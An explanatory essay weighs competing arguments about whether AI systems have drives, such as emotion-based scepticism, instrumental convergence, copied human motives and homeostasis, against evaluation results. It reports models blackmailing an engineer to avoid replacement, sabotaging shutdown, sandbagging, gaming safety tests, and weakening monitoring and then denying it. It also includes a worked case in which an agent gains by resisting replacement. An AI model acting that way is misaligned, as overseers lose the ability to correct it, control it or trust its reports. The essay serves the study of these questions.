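People's views about what intelligence requires affect what they predict AI systems will try to do. Someone who thinks that wanting takes emotion, and that machines have none, may conclude that no machine will ever seek power or resist shutdown. Someone who thinks a system can pursue goals without emotion will not be reassured by that argument. Another argument is based on the human text that models learn from, and another on the needs of living bodies. The predictions conflict, partly because people use the word "want" in different senses.

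### Three senses of "wanting"

Wanting can be a felt desire, such as thirst. It can also be a disposition to keep acting in ways that lead to a result, and to try another way when one fails. A chess program is disposed to win in this sense, because if its opponent blocks one attack, it searches for another. Wanting can also be a consistent ranking of outcomes, so that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk also prefers tea to milk.

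Felt desires, dispositions to act and consistent rankings can each occur without the others. A former smoker may crave a cigarette for years and never light one. A chess program pursues checkmate, but hardly anyone thinks it feels a desire to win. A critic can rank a hundred old films consistently without doing anything about them. To predict what an AI system will do, people need to know its dispositions. Felt desires matter for how people ought to treat the system, and a ranking helps with prediction only if the system acts on it.

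### No emotion, so no drives

The psychologist Steven Pinker is the best-known defender of the view that machines have no drives to fear. Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, quotes his complaint that doomsday scenarios project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador make a similar case in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They say that intelligence no more produces a drive to dominate than horns do, and that among animals such a drive seems to go with testosterone rather than with intelligence. Orangutans, for example, are very intelligent, but the females do not seek dominance. The argument can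 be set out as follows:

1. In people, the urges to survive and dominate come from emotions and instincts that natural selection produced.
2. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection and have no such emotions or instincts.
3. So they do not have these urges.
4. So they will not seek power or resist shutdown.

The fourth line does not follow from the first three, which are about felt urges. It is about what a system is disposed to do, and a system might resist shutdown for some reason other than an urge to survive. Pinker, LeCun and Zador all accept that intelligent machines pursue goals. In a lecture published in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Pinker describes wanting and trying as goal states that guide thinking, using feedback about how far the present situation is from the goal. By that definition, a machine without any emotion can want things.

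Edge's *Caring Machines* avoids the gap by denying that anything can make decisions without felt desire. The essay compares an unfeeling machine to Damasio's patient Elliot and to people whose depression keeps them in bed for days because they expect no pleasure from anything. It predicts that such a machine "will remain forever bedbound". Denying that decisions are possible without felt desire makes the argument valid, but the prediction has failed. Language-model agents choose suppliers, set prices and revise their plans over thousands of steps. Functional emotions may make this possible, but if so, they are enough for a machine to act, whether or not it feels them.

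Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* gives a better reason for expecting machines to accept shutdown, arguing that properly designed AI systems have goals that are conditional and under outside control. An agent whose goal is to work on a report until someone tells it to stop has no reason to prevent that instruction. This argument depends on the design of the goal, so it would apply equally to a machine with emotions. However, developers train language models rather than writing goals into them, and then test what the models are disposed to do.

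Pinker also considers a machine that keeps the water behind a dam at the right level by flooding a town. He replies that intelligence includes interpreting what people mean and balancing conflicting goals, so a machine clever enough to be dangerous would not make such a mistake. That is a good reply if the danger is misunderstanding. But a machine could understand what people meant without being disposed to do it, just as a con artist can understand what his victims want and still cheat them.

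### Almost any goal, similar means

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro drew the opposite conclusion from the same separation of intelligence and emotion. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016), he considers a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play when it is off, so it should try to stop people from turning it off. By the same reasoning, it should acquire resources that would improve its play and resist changes to its goal. The robot does not have to fear anything for this reasoning to apply. Omohundro thinks the logic holds for anything trying to accomplish something, including companies and committees, whether or not it evolved.

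*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) defines "drives" as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an inner tug that willpower might resist. He points out in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, but most people have good reason to do it whatever else they want.

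Bostrom divided the argument into two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Staying in operation is one example, and keeping the same final goals is another. Together the theses support this argument:

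1. A capable system can have almost any final goal, and needs no emotion to pursue it.
2. Staying in operation, keeping its goals and gaining resources would help it achieve most of those goals.
3. A capable system will recognise this and act accordingly.
4. So, unless its designers prevent it, a capable system will tend to resist shutdown and seek resources.

LeCun and Zador believe something close to the orthogonality thesis, since they say that intelligence supplies the means and not the goal, but they disagree with Bostrom about what follows. A critic of the thesis might say that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover what is morally right and want to do it. Bostrom answers that by "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which a system could have without that moral insight. He also claims only that most combinations of intelligence and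 goals are possible, so it might still be hard to build a system with a particular goal.

The third step is the most open to doubt, because having a reason to do something is different from being disposed to do it. More money would help most people achieve most of their goals, yet few rob banks, because they might get caught and because they care about other things, including not being thieves. An agent that cares only about finishing today's task has little use for power next year. Bostrom himself lists exceptions. Software that can copy itself may not care whether any particular copy survives, and an agent may change its goals so that others will trust it. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous partly because it has a single goal without limits. An assistant that also gives weight to its instructions would have a reason to let people switch it off.

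### Motives copied from people

A language model learns about human motives from what people have written, and further training teaches it to act as one character, a helpful assistant. Many people therefore expect a model to behave as the character it is playing would. Anthropic's research on emotion vectors supports part of this argument, since it suggests that concepts learned from human writing affect what a model does.

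Bostrom similarly suggested that we might predict a machine's motives if it inherited them from a human, though he was discussing detailed simulations of human brains. He warned that the copying process or later changes could corrupt those motives. The warning applies even more to language models, because training that rewards completing tasks can give a model dispositions that no character in its training text had.

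It is also hard to know which character a model will imitate, since human writing contains both loyal butlers and murderous computers. The argument therefore gives a definite prediction only if we know what brings out each character. The obvious candidates are the instructions, the way someone describes the situation, and the model's training as an assistant. If these explain the behaviour, small changes to the story should change what the model does, even when they don't affect whether it can achieve its goal.

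A model that is only playing a part can still do real harm, for example if it plays a ruthless machine while it has access to a company's email. People sometimes conclude that such behaviour is harmless, as it would be for an actor, who uses a rubber dagger and drops the part when the play ends.

### Something at stake

Another argument is that a machine cannot have motives of its own unless something is at stake for it. The neuroscientist Kingson Man and Damasio made it in a 2019 paper, *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio asked whose goals these are. They argued that animals' goals ultimately come from the need to stay alive, and that animals can tell from their feelings how well they are doing. They proposed building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that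 the robots could suffer damage, would have to regulate their own internal condition, and might come to care about what they do.

Dreyfus, who thought purposes had to come from the organism itself, would have had some sympathy with this argument. If it is right, current models have no motives of their own, whatever their output suggests, and machines would acquire them only if engineers gave them homeostasis or something like it. Ma and Narayanan object that survival is just one difficult goal among others. Man and Damasio could answer that survival is special because a creature that fails at it can't pursue anything else. But Omohundro gives the same reason for expecting a chess robot to protect itself, and the robot has no homeostasis. An agent may pursue a goal someone gave it just as persistently as a goal of its own. The argument is therefore better as an account of why things matter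 to a creature than as a prediction that systems without homeostasis will be passive.

Researchers also disagree about whether artificial homeostasis would make machines kinder or more self-protective. Man and Damasio hoped for kindness, and proposed that a robot should follow two provisional rules, to feel good and to feel empathy. The second rule can determine whether a robot has a reason to share. Suppose a robot is best off with a charge of 100, and its discomfort is the square of its distance from that level, so each lost unit matters more as its charge gets lower. It has a charge of 80, and a second robot has 20. If the first robot gives away 10 units, its discomfort rises from 400 to 900, so it has a reason to keep its charge. Now suppose it also feels half of the second robot's discomfort. Giving away the 10 units lowers that half from 3,200 to 2,450. The first robot's total discomfort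 then falls from 3,600 to 3,350, so it has a reason to share.

In 2024 Naoto Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in simulations. Agents did not help a partner merely because they could observe that it was short of energy. So homeostasis alone is not enough to make a machine kind. *Caring Machines* makes the same point about animals, arguing that sharks and dolphins can both feel but only dolphins feel for others. It urges anyone who builds feeling machines to make them like dolphins in this respect.

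Even a robot with empathy might protect itself, because another robot's discomfort gives it a reason to share its charge but not to let an engineer switch it off. Homeostasis would also make survival a final goal. A machine that values survival only as a means should stop caring about it when someone else can finish the job, but a machine that has to maintain itself would not. A robot that feels better when it detects less distress might also avoid people who are suffering instead of helping them. Designers could try to prevent all this by adjusting what the robot regulates, but its good behaviour would then depend on their getting the goal right, which is the same difficulty they face with machines that have no homeostasis.

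### An agent about to be replaced

Suppose an agent is checking a company's accounts and needs three more days to finish. It reads in an email that the company will replace it with a newer model tonight. It could write notes for its successor, ask for a delay, or secretly try to prevent the replacement.

Anyone who concludes that an AI system has no drives because it lacks emotion will expect it to write the notes or to keep going until it stops.

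On Omohundro and Bostrom's view, whether the agent should resist replacement depends on its goal and on what the company plans to do with the accounts. Suppose its only goal is that somebody finishes the check. The chance of this is 90% if the agent stays and 85% if its successor takes over. An attempt to prevent the replacement would work one time in five. If it fails, the company will distrust the work already done, and the chance falls to 50%. An attempt therefore gives a chance of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%, which is less than 85%, so the agent should write the notes. But if the company is also abandoning the check, the chance is zero unless the agent stays. An attempt raises it to 0.2 × 90% = 18%, so an agent with only this goal should resist. It should also resist if its goal is to finish the check itself, because no successor can do that for it.

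If the agent has copied its motives from human writing, the tone of the email may matter more than these numbers. The agent may write good notes, as a conscientious accountant would when leaving a job. But if the messages read like a thriller, with a hostile manager who has a guilty secret, it may do what a cornered character would do in such a story.

Man and Damasio's argument implies that an agent without homeostasis has nothing to lose from being deactivated, so any resistance would come from its instructions or training rather than a motive of its own. An agent that had homeostasis and treated deactivation as damage might resist even if its successor would do a better job or it had no task at all.

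### Consistent rankings that do not motivate

The best evidence that models have rankings comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, who asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes. These included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers gave each outcome x a position on a scale, μ(x), with some random variation σ²(x), and looked for the values that best fitted the choices. On this model, the probability of choosing x over y is

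Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x is at 2, y is at 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or 84%.

Larger models' choices fitted such a scale better. The largest models' preferences were circular (x over y, y over z, and z over x) less than 1% of the time. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their top-ranked option over 60% of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

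Mazeika and colleagues also looked for tendencies like those Omohundro predicted. Larger models were less willing to accept a future in which their strong preferences had reversed. But they were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion, and their moderate liking for other kinds of power did not grow with their abilities. The researchers stress that none of this shows models actively resisting changes to their values. The preference rankings of capable models also resembled each other, probably because the models learned from much of the same text. This fits the idea that models copy their values from human writing.

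A model that ranks outcomes consistently may still do nothing to bring about the ones it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first confirmed that the models' rankings were consistent: the rankings predicted an average of 94% of choices that had not been used to fit them. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a competition. They were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. In one version, the model had ranked that outcome highly, such as saving lives in a country it favoured. In the other, the model had ranked it low. Three other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome had been promised.

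| Comparison | How often the first kind of entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The second shows that the models had room to improve and that the judges could detect improvement. High-ranked outcomes produced no better work than no outcome at all, which counts against the explanation that the models did their best for both outcomes because saving lives is good in any country. The models may have doubted that any sponsor existed, but that would not explain why harmful outcomes made their work worse. Training them to refuse harmful requests might explain it.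 On these tasks, the models' consistent rankings did not work as incentives, while direct instructions and the role the model was given did.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) also reports that models, like people, often act differently from the preferences they state. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) suggests that if future models diverged from their stated principles in systematic, context-dependent ways, this could be a sign of something close to conscious agency. A less dramatic explanation is that a model learned what people say about their principles from some passages of text and how people act from others.

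### Tests with a threat of replacement

In May 2025, Anthropic described a test resembling the case of the replaced agent. Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails revealing that a new AI system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84% of runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair to prevent its replacement, even when the emails said that the new system shared its values. It did so more often when the new system did not. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other options. When it had more, it usually appealed to the company's decision-makers instead.

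These results count against the prediction that a system without an evolved survival instinct will accept replacement. They only partly fit Bostrom's theory. An agent that resists in order to protect its goals should resist more when its successor has different goals, and Claude did. But it should have much less reason to resist a more capable successor that shares its values. Claude's 84% rate of resistance in that case suggests that it was also disposed to avoid replacement as an end in itself, or that it was following the scenario's storyline.

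Critics prefer the second explanation. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes another well-known test, in which researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. A company email then explained that the chatbot was being shut down because the company no longer shared that aim. The email also described how the chatbot might copy itself to a new server. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had concluded from a similar story that AI systems "want to survive like we do". When the magazine asked him whether Claude had a survival instinct, he answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it needs to survive.

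Hinton's answer states Omohundro's argument well, but it does not support "like we do", which suggests a felt desire or at least a wish to survive for its own sake. The critics are right that the goal came from the instructions and the plan came from the email. Such a test can show that a model will evade shutdown when someone gives it a goal without limits, as Omohundro predicted, but not that the model has a survival instinct. Similarly, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes did badly on purpose in a test to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal, and that strongly worded goals in its instructions significantly influenced its deceptive behaviour.

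In a simpler test in 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged the shutdown, even in a few runs where its instructions said to allow it. Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, suspected that models were confused about which instruction took priority. When they told the models clearly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, the resistance they had been studying disappeared. A model with a strong wish to survive would probably have kept resisting, so the result fits better with models that had learned to finish tasks and to follow instructions when they were clear.

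### Models that recognise a test

All these experiments are harder to interpret if the model suspects that the situation is not real. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean elaborate reasoning about what a test or training task is meant to reward. By the end of one kind of training, this reasoning had become so elaborate that OpenAI's researchers found it hard to tell whether a model thought it was in a test.

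Suspicion of being tested can change a model's behaviour considerably. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made hardly any difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author describes the work as very tentative.

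These figures do not support the idea that models misbehave only because they recognise the scenario as fiction. Fable 5.2 behaved better when it was told about the test. In a later version of the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 threatened the executive in 55% of runs where it said it believed the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. But the results do not rule out role-play, because a model that notices a test may start to play a well-behaved assistant, and one that does not may be playing a part in the story. The results mainly show that good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

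### Reasoning about training, and persistence without a motive

In October 2026 Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally considered how its actions would shape later models. Nobody had set out to produce this disposition. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, noticed it in transcripts of ordinary tests whose tasks did not mention training or future models. For example, GLM-5.3 reasoned that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely, and took this into account in deciding what to do.

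This is close to what Bostrom expected of an agent that wants to keep its goals. The model also used the reasoning to choose an action, which goes further than preferring one imagined future to another. In these examples GLM-5.3 seemed to think it was protecting goals that its developers wanted it to have. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could reason the same way and behave well in training so that training doesn't change those goals. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of metagaming and the pursuit of reward. If they are right, we don't need an instinct or a character in a story to explain it. But AI researchers have discussed the idea at length, so the model could also have copied it from something it read.

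In the same month, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents tried too hard to finish their work, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

An agent can be disposed to persist too long without having a felt desire or a long-term plan. If training rewards agents for completing tasks, they may learn to get past whatever is in their way. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes between knowing the consequences of an action and giving them weight when deciding what to do. An agent might be able to explain why switching off monitoring is dangerous, but give that danger little weight after struggling with an obstacle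 for a long time. Similarly, people who know the risks of driving tired may still drive on through the night because they are nearly home.

This explanation predicts that an agent with a habit of overcoming obstacles will interfere with monitoring that gets in its way. Unlike Omohundro's explanation, it also predicts that the agent will not gather resources in advance or try to protect itself between tasks. The false denial is harder to explain as persistence, because the obstacle was already gone. It might have been an attempt to avoid correction, or just an unreliable report of what the agent had done. Even if the motive was benign, the monitoring was just as weak as it would have been if the agent had wanted power.

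### Telling the arguments apart

Researchers could run many versions of the case of the replaced agent and change one thing at a time.

| Argument | What should change the agent's behaviour | What would count against the argument |
|---|---|---|
| No emotion, so no drives | Nothing, since it should always accept replacement | Resistance that no instruction or story invites |
| Almost any goal, similar means | Whether its goal will be achieved without it | Equal resistance when its successor would do the job as well |
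| Motives copied from people | The tone of the messages and the character it plays | The same behaviour in a dull version and a dramatic one |
| Something at stake | Whether it has an internal condition to maintain | Lasting efforts to protect itself, between tasks, in a system without one |

The emails could be as dull as real ones, and the agent should have honest ways to object. It should also believe that the situation is real, which is getting harder to arrange. One solution is to study records of agents doing real work. Zhou and Ackerman's method would also help, since they checked that the models could respond to other prompts before concluding that the promised outcomes did not motivate the models.

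Developers could test whether models learned from stories to resist shutdown by training two copies of a model on the same text, except that one copy would see no stories or articles about machines that fight shutdown. If the two resisted equally often, the stories would not be the explanation, though the model could still have copied the motive from people who fight to keep their jobs. Researchers could also test whether an agent resists replacement because it pushes through any obstacle to its current task or because it is protecting a long-term goal. They could announce the replacement while the agent has nothing to do. It would then have no obstacle to push through, so it would have a reason to act only if it were protecting a long-term goal.
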